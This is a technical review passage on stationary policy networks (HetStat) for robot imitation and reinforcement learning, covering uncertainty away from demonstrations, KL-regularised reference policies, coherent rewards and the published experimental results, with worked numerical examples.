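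The formula needs an estimate of how familiar the input is. One option is to fit a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of several, to the features of the training data and use its density. If d is a state's distance from the centre of the data in standard deviations, and the gate gives the two parts equal weight at d = 3, the clone's weight is 0.92 at d = 2, 0.03 at d = 4 and 0.0003 at d = 5. The designer chooses where the switch happens, and the clone's influence falls towards zero beyond that distance.

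This control has drawbacks. At the centre of the data, the same gate still gives the uniform distribution a weight of 1.1%, or about two random commands in a 200-step task. The mixture is also no longer Gaussian in latent space, so the exact formula for the KL penalty does not apply. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that density in feature space can fail when features collapse. Modelling the density of the raw inputs avoids that problem, but *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is harder than the classification itself.

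### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid and colleagues give a classifier an extra class. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last layer's features, while the other logits are weighted sums of the features themselves. The extra logit therefore eventually exceeds the others if the features keep growing.

In the earlier two-action policy, for example, the features were h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s − 4), where s is the distance in centimetres to the left of the cup. Suppose the extra logit is 0.01(h₁² + h₂²) − 3.

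| Distance to the left of the cup | "Right", without the extra class | "Right", with the extra class | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 cm | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10 cm (last demonstration) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 20 cm | 0.985 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 30 cm | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The extra class could trigger the policy's fallback, which could be random movement, holding still or anything else the designer chooses.

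Rashid and colleagues prove two results about inputs scaled up without limit. With any network, the probability of an original class cannot approach 1. With a ReLU network, the extra class becomes the most probable one in almost every direction, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Neither result gives the distance at which this happens. In the example, the extra class becomes the most probable at some point between 20 and 30 cm to the left of the cup. It never becomes the most probable to the right, where both features stay at zero and the condition fails.

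The distance depends on the extra class's weights, which the method trains on a separate set of unfamiliar examples that the designer has to supply. Layer normalisation, which rescales each input's features to a standard size, bounds the ordinary logits, so their confidence cannot grow without limit. But it also stops the growth that the extra class relies on.

### Training on artificial outliers

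A designer can also use unfamiliar examples to train the network's ordinary outputs. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on such examples. For a policy, the designer could generate artificial states and penalize the policy's divergence from the uniform distribution in those states.

This approach gives no guarantee away from the artificial states. In an illustration by Rashid and colleagues, the classifier's confidence fell with distance from the data, then rose again further out. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts this, because it applies to a ReLU network regardless of how it was trained. HetStat's bounded periodic features would prevent the unlimited growth, but gaps between the artificial states would remain. The door task has 39 state variables, and even halving each one's range gives about 5.5 × 10¹¹ regions. Many of these would contain only impossible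 states, such as a finger inside the door. Artificial states that resemble the demonstrations would also make the clone less accurate.

The reward refinement of Watson and colleagues has a similar effect, but it works only on states the robot has visited. They compare it to methods that enforce a prior on a network's predictions instead of on its weights.

Outlier training could also reduce feature collapse in HetStat, but only if the penalty on artificial states trains the earlier layers. If the penalty used the same stop-gradient that HetStat's cloning loss applies to the likelihood, it could adjust only the last layer's weights, and the last layer always gives the same output for two states with identical features.

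## How an uncertain reference policy changes learning

Palenicek and colleagues use a cloned policy as the reference policy for later learning, and Watson and colleagues also use theirs to supply the reward. In both cases, what the arm learns to do over the table's edge depends on what the clone outputs there.

### The KL-regularised update

Take a single state and hold the critic's estimates Q(a) fixed. KL-regularised learning looks for the policy π that maximises

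E_π[Q(a)] − α KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and α is the temperature. For a finite list of actions, the KL divergence is Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. A Lagrange multiplier λ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

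Q(a) − α(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) then gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

The new policy is the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows with the critic's estimate. Watson and colleagues compare this to Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the factor as the likelihood. An action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however good it is, and an action with a very small probability needs a very high estimate to become likely.

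Suppose the arm is over the table's edge, to the left of the cup. The critic's estimate is 1 for moving right, back over the table, and 0 for the other three actions. With a temperature of 0.5, the factor for moving right is e², or about 7.4. If the reference is uniform, the new policy moves right with probability 0.71. With the same critic estimates but a reference that gives "left" a probability of 0.97 and each other action 0.01, the new policy moves right with probability 0.07 and left with probability 0.91.

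A uniform reference turns the penalty into a reward for entropy. For one motor with commands between −1 and 1, the divergence from the uniform distribution is log 2 − H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The constant log 2 doesn't affect which policy is best, so the penalty is equivalent to adding αH(π) to the objective. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, uses this bonus in every state. With a stationary reference, the penalty favours imitation near the demonstrations and becomes approximately an entropy bonus far from them, without a switching rule.

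Practical algorithms only approximate this update. The critic's estimates change as the policy changes, so training alternates between the two networks. The policy network also usually can't represent the product of π₀ and the exponential factor exactly, so training moves it closer to that product in states sampled from stored experience.

### Two references over the table's edge

An example with continuous commands shows how much the reference's variance matters. The example has one motor and ignores the tanh function. The critic's estimate over the edge is Q(a) = −½(a + 0.5)², so the best command is −0.5. The temperature is 0.01, which Palenicek and colleagues used for seven of their eleven tasks.

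The factor exp(Q/α) has the shape of a Gaussian with mean −0.5 and variance α. Multiplying it by a Gaussian reference with mean m and standard deviation s gives another Gaussian, with

mean = (m/s² − 0.5/α) / (1/s² + 1/α), variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/α).

The new mean is a weighted average of the reference's mean and the critic's best command. The critic's weight is 1/α, which is 100 here. The reference's weight is 400 when it is confident, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but about 1.2 when it is broad, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

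| Reference | New mean | New standard deviation | Average Q under the reference | Average Q under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.98 | −0.63 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.9 | −0.49 | 0.10 | −0.53 | −0.005 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.29 | −0.005 |

With the confident wrong reference, the arm still moves in the wrong direction after the update. Palenicek and colleagues cite a guarantee that the exact update never lowers the average Q in any state. The first row satisfies this guarantee because the average Q rises from −0.98 to −0.63, but that is still far below the best possible value of 0. The guarantee also applies to the critic's estimates, which may be wrong in a state the arm has hardly visited.

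Lowering the temperature gives the critic more weight. At 0.001, which Palenicek and colleagues used for their other four tasks, the confident wrong reference gives a new mean of −0.10. The temperature would have to fall to about 0.000018 for the mean to reach −0.49.

But the same temperature also applies above the cup, where the clone is right and the critic may be wrong. Suppose the clone's command there has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a poorly trained critic again gives its highest value to −0.5. The new mean is 0.14 at a temperature of 0.01, −0.27 at 0.001 and −0.49 at 0.000018. The lowest temperature corrects the clone's error over the edge, but above the cup it replaces the clone's good command with one close to the critic's bad one. Palenicek and colleagues give this as a reason to change the reference instead of only lowering the temperature. If the reference's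 variance rises away from the data, the penalty can be strong above the cup and weak over the edge at the same temperature.

### Small variances and large gradients

Training reaches the new policy through many small gradient steps, and a very confident reference can disrupt these as well. The learning policy calculates its command as a function of random noise and its own weights. At each sampled command a, a Gaussian reference with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ contributes

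α(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

to the gradient of the policy's loss with respect to that command. Proposition 1 of Rudner and colleagues states the consequence. For a fixed distance between the command and the reference's mean, this contribution grows as 1/σ₀², so the gradient for the policy's weights grows without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero.

In the example, the best command, −0.5, is 1.4 away from the confident reference's mean. At that command, the confident reference's contribution has a size of 5.6 when σ₀ is 0.05, 140 when σ₀ is 0.01 and 14,000 when σ₀ is 0.001. The broad reference's contribution is only 0.006. The critic's slope never exceeds 1.5 for commands between −1 and 1.

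Rudner and colleagues found that the gradients for training the critic grow similarly. Their critic's estimates include future penalties, so a reference policy that is narrow beyond the table's edge also lowers the estimated value of states that lead there.

One experiment tested the effect of variance alone, using a reference policy whose mean commands reached 60% of the best performance on simulated walking tasks. The means stayed fixed, and the variance was set to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients grew sharply, and learning became unstable or reached lower returns. Smaller variances caused numerical overflow. The experiment supports the proposition, but it can't show the benefit of being confident in some states and uncertain in others, because the variance never differed between states.

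A reference distribution with heavier tails reduces the problem. With a Laplace reference, the contribution has size α/b, where b is the distribution's scale, so it grows as 1/b instead of 1/σ₀² and doesn't depend on how far the command is from the reference mean. With a scale of 0.05, the contribution would be 0.2 instead of 5.6. In Rudner and colleagues' experiments, a Laplace reference did slightly better than SAC without demonstrations on a four-legged walking robot, but the simulated hand learned nothing useful on either of its two tasks. The Laplace policy's spread also shrank in states away from the demonstrations.

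### Tests with a Gaussian-process reference

Rudner and colleagues' remedy was to use a Gaussian process as the reference, a method they call N-PPAC (Non-Parametric Prior Actor-Critic). The Gaussian process's variance rises away from the data, as in the earlier example with one demonstration. They tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. They also tested it on the simulated hand, which had to rotate a pen or open a door, with a reward only for success.

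On the door task, N-PPAC reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, which keeps the policy close to the data without a separate reference policy, needed four times as many steps. On the walking tasks, Rudner and colleagues found that BRAC, which used the same actor-critic algorithm with a neural-network reference, learned more slowly than N-PPAC and ended with lower returns.

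These comparisons don't show whether the Gaussian process helped through its variance or through better mean commands. Rudner and colleagues therefore reran the door task with references that shared the Gaussian process's means and differed only in variance. Following those mean commands without further learning opened the door in about 80% of attempts.

The learned policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's own variance. With variances from neural networks, including an ensemble and a network with Monte Carlo dropout, success never exceeded 20% and later declined. Dropout switches off random units and uses the spread of the resulting outputs as the variance. The reference was already good at the task, but it led to a much worse policy when its variance was wrong. This is the clearest evidence that the reference's uncertainty matters in its own right, although it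 comes from a single task with six random seeds.

The reference policies' means in this test probably weren't extreme in unfamiliar states. A Gaussian process's mean returns to its prior value far from the data, so the unsuccessful references may have had very low variance around a fairly neutral command. Even a moderate command can hinder learning if the penalty for deviating from it is too strong.

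A minimum variance limits the size of the gradients, but it didn't solve the problem. In all of Rudner and colleagues' experiments, the neural-network references, including the ensembles, had a minimum variance of about 0.01. In the worked example, raising the variance of the confident, wrong reference from 0.0025 to 0.01 only moves the new mean from 0.62 to 0.20, which is still in the wrong direction. A higher minimum would help over the table's edge, but it would also weaken the penalty above the cup, just as a lower temperature does.

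Another experiment varied the number of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. With 15 demonstrations, reference policies based on a Gaussian process, an ensemble and dropout all did well, the Gaussian process best. With one demonstration, returns with the Gaussian process stayed as high, and its lead over the other two grew. One demonstration leaves more states unfamiliar, so the reference policy's behaviour away from the data affects more of the learning. That demonstration still contained 1,000 steps of a repetitive running motion, and a task with more varied starting positions could need more examples.

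Rudner and colleagues also timed an epoch of training, which involved 1,000 batches of states, on one graphics card.

| Task | Recorded actions | Neural-network reference | Gaussian-process reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s |
| HalfCheetah | 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s |
| HalfCheetah | 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s |
| Door | 1,000 | 19.6 s | 23.8 s |
| Door | 5,000 | 19.6 s | 33.6 s |

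The paper describes the increase in training time as modest, which is fair for the smaller datasets, but with 15,000 recorded actions each epoch took nearly four times as long. On HalfCheetah, one demonstration gave equally good returns, so a designer could have avoided most of the extra time by using less data.

### Turning the clone into a reward

The KL-regularised update finds the best policy for a given reward. An engineer who has demonstrations but no numerical reward can invert the update, as Watson and colleagues do, to find a reward under which the cloned policy is already the best one. They call this a coherent reward, and refinement adjusts this reward.

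Write p for the uniform reference and q for the policy that the update produces. With its normalising constant, the update is

q(a | s) = p(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α),

where V(s) is the value of the state, including the penalty. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α log(q/p) + V(s). By definition, Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the average value of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. Setting the two expressions equal gives

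α log(q(a | s)/p(a | s)) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The left side can be computed from the cloned policy alone. The right side is the true reward plus a shaping term, which depends on the values of the states the agent leaves and enters. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such a term doesn't change which policy is best. Over a whole episode, each later state's value is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's value remains, and the policy can't affect that.

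*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for tasks of fixed length. The logarithm of the expert's action probability is a shaped version of the true reward, and shaping doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies. Both results assume that the expert follows the policy given by the KL-regularised update, which is somewhat random but favours better actions.

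If we add one imaginary count to every cell in the earlier table of arm positions and use a temperature of 1, the reward log(q/p) takes the following values.

| Position of the arm | Left | Right | Lower | Close gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cup | −1.79 | −1.79 | 1.15 | −0.69 |
| Left of the cup | −1.10 | 0.85 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Gripper around the cup | −1.79 | −1.79 | −1.79 | 1.25 |
| Over the table's edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

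Watson and colleagues intend every demonstrated action to have a reward of zero or more. The table mostly fits this, but closing the gripper above the cup has a reward of −0.69 because the demonstrators did it in only 2 of 20 visits, which is less often than chance.

The zeros over the edge mean only that the method has no evidence for preferring one action to another. Above the cup, the reward reflects what an expert chose, but the clone has no expert choices to copy over the edge, so the equation provides no information about the true reward there.

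### Starting from a policy that is already optimal

The coherent reward addresses unlearning, the early loss of a cloned policy's skill. If the reward or the critic starts random, the clone is almost certainly not the best policy under it, so the first updates move the policy away from the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for adversarial imitation learning, in which a reward function and a policy train against each other. The bound has one term for the initial policy's error and another for the initial reward's error, and cloning reduces only the policy term.

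Their experiments on eight simulated control tasks fit this explanation. With only a cloned policy, learning was about as fast as starting from scratch, but also using the policy's log-probabilities as the initial reward made learning faster and more stable.

Under the coherent reward, the clone is optimal from the start as long as learning uses the same temperature α and the uniform reference p. Nothing would then change during learning, so Watson and colleagues use a lower temperature, β, for the learning stage. For a learning policy π, the average reward minus the penalty in a state equals

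(α − β) KL(π ‖ p) − α KL(π ‖ q).

If β equals α, only the second term remains, and the best choice in every state is to copy the clone. If β is lower, the first term adds value to states where the policy can differ from uniform without departing from the clone, which are the states near the demonstrations. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, following the clone is worth 0.61 per step above the cup, 0.28 to the left of it and 0.78 with the gripper around it. Over the edge, where q equals p, the expression becomes −β KL(π ‖ p), which is never positive.

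When Watson and colleagues tried the uniform reference during learning, the policies diverged, so they replaced it with the clone, which then supplied both the reward and the reference. They note that this keeps the entropy bonus in unfamiliar states only if the clone behaves like a stationary process.

### How the reward draws the arm back

The coherent reward doesn't directly reward the arm for leaving the table's edge, since every action there earns zero. The incentive comes from later steps, through the critic. Suppose that moving right from the edge puts the arm to the left of the cup, from where it can move right, lower and close the gripper, ending the episode. With rewards from the table and a discount factor of 0.9, the total is

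0 + 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.81 × 1.15 + 0.73 × 1.25 ≈ 2.6.

Waiting one step before going back reduces this to about 2.3, and staying over the edge forever earns nothing. The best action is therefore to return at once, even though no demonstrator showed how. Behavioural cloning provides no such incentive, because its loss does not depend on where an action leads.

The arm still has to learn that moving right leads back. A trained critic might generalise this from similar states, but otherwise the arm must try the movement, which the near-uniform policy makes possible but not especially likely. Moving right also earns no more immediate reward than any other movement. Knocking the cup off the table earns zero at that step, the same as holding still, and is worse only because the arm loses future reward it could have collected.

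Confident errors reverse the incentive to return to the cup. Suppose an ordinary network gives "left" a probability of 0.97 over the edge and each other action 0.01. Moving left then earns 1.36, more than any demonstrated action in the table, and moving right earns −3.22. Returning to the cup is now worth about −0.6 in total. If the network makes the same error further out, moving left forever is worth about 13.6. Reinforcement learning would then train the arm to move away from the cup, and a better algorithm would learn this mistake more reliably. If the clone is also the reference policy, the penalty also pushes the arm away from the cup.

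In Watson and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the rewards derived from an ordinary network were strongly positive in some regions without data and strongly negative in others. Such errors make a stationary policy more important for the coherent reward than for the KL penalty. With a KL penalty, a confident but wrong reference slows or limits learning, but the task's own reward can still correct the critic. The coherent reward comes from the cloned policy, so there is no separate signal to correct false rewards, and they persist until refinement reduces them.

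The theory of Xu and colleagues doesn't remove this risk. They argue that the clone's log-probabilities remain accurate near the expert's states, even if the clone drifts when it runs by itself. Their bound on the reward's error contains a factor C, the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. If the clone can reach a state that the expert never visits, such as the table's edge, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Their algorithm keeps adjusting the reward as the agent gathers experience, which can correct errors in states the agent has already visited.

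### When the coherent reward misleads

The reward's sign can cause problems even when the clone behaves as intended. Many manipulation tasks end as soon as the robot succeeds. If most rewards are positive, the robot can collect more reward by postponing success, for example by keeping the gripper closed around the cup without lifting it. Watson and colleagues avoid this by subtracting an upper bound on the reward, which makes every reward zero or negative. In the example, subtracting 1.25 gives each step over the edge a reward of −1.25, which strengthens the incentive to return and finish. But negative rewards also favour ending the episode early, so this correction could encourage the robot to fail in a task that also ends on failure.

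The reward can also be too weak to separate good actions from bad ones. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used the method to fine-tune the robot model π0.5. They kept the large model fixed, trained a small HetStat policy alongside it and calculated the reward from the small policy. In the first version, the small policy learned a correction to add to π0.5's command. In another, it learned to imitate the demonstrators directly, and the robot carried out the average of its command and π0.5's.

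Scherer and colleagues compared the rewards for demonstrated actions with those for actions the robot took before any reinforcement learning. Across the simulated tasks, the averaging version separated the two groups much more clearly. They suggest that the correcting policy had mostly learned π0.5's approximation errors rather than the demonstrators' behaviour. A clone can therefore fit its training targets and still produce a poor reward if those targets contain little information about the expert's behaviour.

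A coherent reward also carries over the demonstrators' faults. Scherer and colleagues give hesitation as an example. If the demonstrators often paused above the cup, the clone gives pausing a high probability, so pausing earns a positive reward and further learning reinforces it.

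## What experiments with stationary policy networks have measured

Researchers have mostly judged HetStat by how quickly a robot learns a task and how often it then succeeds. The benefit has depended on the cloned policy's other role in the method, either as a source of reward or as a reference.

### The first tests

Watson and colleagues' full method, CSIL, clones an expert, derives the coherent reward from the clone and then trains the policy further on that reward. They first tested it without a neural network, in small worlds where they could build the target rule by counting. One world had a single starting state, a goal and a forbidden state with a large penalty. They calculated each policy from the world's known dynamics without wind, their term for random disturbances, and then tested it with wind.

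In the wind, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044 and the clone alone 0.002. If the clone followed the target rule, it chose actions uniformly at random wherever the wind blew it off the recorded path, and it rarely recovered. CSIL did better because it could compute a way back to rewarded states. A simpler reward that only separated recorded choices from all others also scored 0.044, so the benefit did not depend on the exact form of the coherent reward.

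These scores include the penalty for entering the forbidden state, which makes this test a closer measure of safety than any of the later ones. But no agent practised in these worlds, so the test can't measure how often an agent would enter that state while learning.

The main tests used HetStat networks on simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each result, or five when the robot learned from camera images.

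| Tasks | Result for CSIL |
|---|---|
| Four walking robots (Gym) | close to the best baseline |
| Humanoid (Gym) | struggled, even with 200 demonstrations |
| Simulated hand (Adroit) | matched or beat its clone, while several baselines struggled |
| Manipulation from numerical states (robomimic) | solved all three tasks, with up to 200 human demonstrations |
| Manipulation from images (robomimic) | solved the simpler tasks but not NutAssemblySquare |

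The baselines also learned a reward from the demonstrations or constructed one. In the summary charts, Watson and colleagues reported the highest value that the lower quartile across seeds reached during training. This measure penalises a method that works on only a few seeds, but it does not show any loss of skill before or after the best point.

In both tasks where CSIL failed, the clone was already poor. But CSIL solved some other tasks from a single demonstration even though the clone was ineffective there too. Watson and colleagues say that predicting when a clone will provide a useful reward is an unsolved problem.

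### Moving HetStat into other methods

Watson and colleagues added parts of CSIL to two baselines, IQLearn and PPIL, to find out which parts mattered. Both baselines learn a reward and a policy together. Some of the tests were offline, meaning that the agent learned from a fixed set of past experience instead of practising.

| Change | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines start from a clone | Gym | small early drop as the policy lost its skill |
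| Baselines start from a clone, with a KL penalty and ordinary networks | simulated hand, offline Gym | better start, but still unstable |
| Baselines use HetStat, without the other changes | Gym | no significant difference |
| Baselines start from a clone, with a KL penalty and HetStat | simulated hand, offline Gym | better, especially with more demonstrations, but less stable than CSIL |
| CSIL uses an ordinary network | not stated | numerical failure |

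The third result fits the theory. When training uses neither a KL penalty towards a cloned policy nor a reward derived from one, later training can correct the policy's output far from the demonstrations, so that output can do little lasting damage. The walking tasks may also have been too easy to show a difference, since several baselines already did well on them.

The second and fourth tests come closest to isolating the effect of HetStat as a reference policy, because they use the same tasks and differ mainly in the network. Watson and colleagues describe an improvement in both but don't quantify the difference between them.

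The last test failed because the ordinary network's log-probabilities, which CSIL uses as rewards, varied so much in size that training broke down. This is strong evidence that the coherent reward needs a policy with controlled outputs. It doesn't show that those outputs must be uniform, because a network that returned to some other moderate distribution might also have kept the rewards within bounds.

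### How XQCfD works

Palenicek and colleagues use the task's own reward, so their experiments test HetStat mainly as a reference policy and a learning network. Their method, XQCfD, extends XQC, a version of SAC designed to learn from few trials. XQC's critic predicts probabilities for 101 possible values of the future reward instead of a single average. It also uses batch normalisation and keeps the length of its weight vectors fixed, which prevents weight growth from slowing learning.

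XQCfD adds demonstrations in five steps:

1. Train a HetStat policy to clone the demonstrations.
2. Freeze one copy as the reference policy and use another as the starting point for learning, so that the KL penalty begins at zero.
3. Train the critic on the demonstrations.
4. Let the robot practise, and store its experience separately from the demonstrations.
5. Update both networks on batches drawn half from the demonstrations and half from practice, with a KL penalty on the policy.

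The third step addresses the unlearning that a random critic causes, and the KL penalty limits the damage from the critic's remaining errors.

### Results on 11 tasks

The tests covered four tasks with the simulated hand, three from robomimic, and four from MimicGen. MimicGen is a related set with longer tasks and more varied starting positions. All the tasks gave a reward only for success. Most came with 200 demonstrations, but StackThree, a cube-stacking task, had 1,000. Palenicek and colleagues ran ten seeds per method.

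The experiments compared XQCfD with cloning alone, with SAC using a HetStat policy, and with RLPD, an earlier method that mixes demonstrations into training. They also tested XQC with a cloned starting policy, with demonstrations in its training data, and with both.

| Task | XQCfD compared with the baselines |
|---|---|
| PickPlaceCan | about 1,000,000 fewer steps of practice |
| Relocate (simulated hand) | about 500,000 fewer |
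| HammerCleanup | about 500,000 fewer |
| Pen (simulated hand) | about 50,000 fewer |
| NutAssemblySquare | small early lead, which soon disappeared |
| MugCleanup | about the same |
| Coffee | the only learning method to succeed at all |
| StackThree | the only learning method to succeed at all, but only 10% better than its clone |

How much practice XQCfD saved depended on how good the clone was. On PickPlaceCan the clone was already close to expert level, and the baselines spent most of their extra practice regaining skill they had lost or learning skill they had never had. On NutAssemblySquare and MugCleanup the clone succeeded in only 20–30% of attempts, so XQCfD had little skill to preserve, and its performance dropped slightly when practice began. Clones trained on fewer demonstrations were weaker, and later learning could be weaker too.

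Palenicek and colleagues also varied the temperature on one task from each set. A lower temperature caused a larger drop in performance at the start of practice but allowed more improvement later, which suited weak clones. They kept the temperature constant within each run and chose between two values according to the task. An engineer with a new task would have to guess the value or use practice to find it, and the reported savings don't include that practice.

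The comparison with RLPD is weaker than the others because RLPD had no published settings for robomimic, and Palenicek and colleagues could not find any that solved the benchmark's tasks. The XQC variants are fairer baselines because they share most of XQCfD's design.

### Removing one part at a time

Palenicek and colleagues also replaced individual parts of XQCfD, which gives three of the four possible combinations of network and penalty.

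| Policy network | KL penalty towards the clone | Entropy bonus instead |
|---|---|---|
| HetStat | full XQCfD | lost its skill and failed to learn on 6 of 11 tasks |
| Ordinary network | clearly worse than HetStat on 6 of 11 tasks | not reported as an ablation |

The paper reports that only Coffee required both HetStat and the penalty. Six of the 11 tasks required HetStat and six required the penalty, so each of the other ten would have needed exactly one. Five of those would have needed only HetStat, including Lift and PickPlaceCan, where the ordinary network converged poorly.

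This conflicts with their explanation that the penalty was unnecessary where the clone had a low success rate, because the clones for Lift and PickPlaceCan were close to expert level. Either more than one task needed both parts, or the explanation is wrong for at least these two tasks.

If the counts are right, a reference policy that is confident but wrong may be worse than none, since an entropy bonus leaves the clone out of the penalty. The missing combination, an ordinary network trained with an entropy bonus, would test this. If it learned well on those five tasks, the problem would lie in using such a network as a reference.

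The closest available comparison is XQC with both a cloned starting policy and demonstrations. It lost much of its skill on PickPlaceCan before recovering. But Palenicek and colleagues specify a HetStat policy only for the SAC baseline and don't state which network the XQC baselines used.

### Later uses

In their work on fine-tuning π0.5, Scherer and colleagues compared XQC with CSIL++, their improved version of CSIL. Both methods used the same HetStat policy, cloned starting point and demonstrations, and both averaged the small policy's command with π0.5's. They differed only in the reward and the KL penalty. The scores below measure failure over 500,000 steps of practice, from 0 if the robot always succeeded to 5 if it never did. Each score is a median over five seeds.

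| Task | π0.5 alone | CSIL++ | XQC with HetStat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.79 |
| Coffee | 1.10 | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Mug Cleanup | 1.60 | 1.06 | 4.12 |
| Threading | 4.30 | 1.04 | 4.83 |
| Nut Assembly | 3.90 | 3.60 | 4.93 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.54 |

XQC did worse than the original model on every task, so starting with a cloned HetStat policy isn't enough to prevent unlearning. The test can't separate the effects of the coherent reward and the KL penalty, because both changed together. CSIL++ also wasn't the best method on every task. ResFit, another way of fine-tuning large models, beat it on Mug Cleanup with a score of 0.73.

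Scherer and colleagues also ran the only test of HetStat on a real robot. An arm had to push a cube along a marked track and over a finish line with a rounded tool that the cube could easily slide off. After 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice, it succeeded almost every time. π0.5 trained instead on 50,000 additional steps of expert demonstrations succeeded about 50% of the time.

In the 2023 workshop paper *Sample-Efficient Online Imitation Learning using Pretrained Behavioural Cloning Policies*, Watson and Peters also added stationary features to a diffusion model and a normalising flow, two other types of policy that can represent more complicated action distributions than a Gaussian. The features reduced erratic behaviour away from the data, but only in a one-dimensional example. Palenicek and colleagues still describe generative policies that output several actions at a time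 as "currently not stationary".

Joe Watson is a co-author of all these papers, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of the HetStat results. Other researchers have reused the coherent reward. *IL-SOAR* (2025), a paper on another imitation method, includes pseudocode for CSIL that fixes the cost of an action at −log π(a | s), where π is the cloned policy. The pseudocode doesn't specify a stationary network, although CSIL's tests suggest that the choice of network is critical.

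NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected Watson and colleagues' paper as a spotlight in 2023. ICML, another such conference, lists the paper by Palenicek and colleagues on its website with an abstract but no reviews. Until the code is available, anyone who wants to check that paper's ablations would have to rebuild XQCfD from the description and the public code for XQC.

### Why HetStat may have helped

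Palenicek and colleagues attribute HetStat's advantage to its higher entropy in unfamiliar states. They don't report this entropy for any of their 11 tasks, and the published evidence that HetStat returns to its prior is limited to one-dimensional illustrations. Two other explanations also fit the results.

HetStat may make the policy easier to train. On PickPlaceCan, Palenicek and colleagues found that the condition number of the policy's loss, which is the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest, was about 100 times lower with HetStat. Gradient descent has to take small steps because of the steep directions, so it makes slow progress in the shallow ones. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, cutting the error in the shallowest direction by 90% takes about 230 steps when the condition number is 100 and about 23,000 when it is 10,000. Optimisers that adjust the step for each weight reduce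 this gap.

Better conditioning could itself result from higher entropy. For a reference policy with standard deviation σ₀, the KL penalty adds a curvature of α/σ₀² with respect to the learning policy's latent mean. At a temperature α of 0.01, this is 4 if σ₀ is 0.05 and 400 if σ₀ is 0.005. An ordinary reference policy that became ten times narrower than HetStat's narrowest output could therefore account for a hundredfold difference in the steepest curvature. Measuring the condition number again without the KL term would show how much of the difference comes from the reference policy.

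The other explanation is that HetStat's smoother features improve cloning or learning near the demonstrations. Replacing HetStat with an ordinary network removes the bottleneck, the periodic units and the distribution over the last layer's weights together. A fairer control would change only the periodic units and keep the other two. Researchers would also need to compare clones with equal success rates, because clone quality had a large effect on XQCfD.

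Using different networks for the reference policy and the learning policy would separate the explanations more directly. An engineer could train both types of network to clone the same demonstrations, then test all four pairings. The KL penalty can still be calculated exactly because both networks output Gaussian latent actions. If the advantage depended on the reference policy's network, that would support the entropy explanation, whereas if it depended on the learning policy's network, better features or conditioning would be more likely.

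Existing evidence suggests that the reference policy matters more than the learning policy. In the door experiment of Rudner and colleagues, the learning policy was an ordinary network. Changing the reference policy's variance, with its mean actions held fixed, determined whether learning succeeded. Using HetStat as the learning policy made no significant difference in IQLearn and PPIL, and it did not stop XQC from unlearning in the tests with π0.5. But none of these experiments used XQCfD, and the door experiment used a Gaussian process instead of HetStat.

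A direct test would be to record the reference policy's entropy in every state the robot visits and that state's distance from the nearest demonstration. If the entropy explanation is right, HetStat's advantage should be largest in runs where the robot spends the most time far from the demonstrations, and the reference policy's entropy should be high in those distant states.

### What the robots did during practice

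None of these experiments counted collisions, damage, dropped objects or violations of a safety limit. The success rates come from separate test episodes with deterministic commands, so they leave out the random actions taken during training. Palenicek and colleagues ran these tests every 10,000 steps for the simulated hand and every 50,000 for the other tasks. A policy could lose and regain its skill between two tests without the results showing it.

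The real-robot test also provides little evidence about uniform action, because the arm only carried out the HetStat policy's command after it was averaged with π0.5's. If π0.5's command for a motor is 0.6 and HetStat's is uniform between −1 and 1, the average is uniform between −0.2 and 0.8. Scherer and colleagues also restricted the arm's control to two dimensions, which leaves fewer ways for a random command to cause harm.

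The number of accidents a robot has during training is the number of practice steps multiplied by the accident rate per step. A policy that learns in fewer steps has fewer opportunities to break something, but its accident rate may be higher if it acts more randomly in unfamiliar states. If one method needs 1.5 million steps to reach a given success rate and another needs 500,000, the faster method causes fewer accidents only if its accident rate is less than three times the slower method's. Simulators already calculate contact forces at every step, so researchers could measure these rates by repeating the published experiments and recording the forces.

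## What random actions do in unfamiliar states

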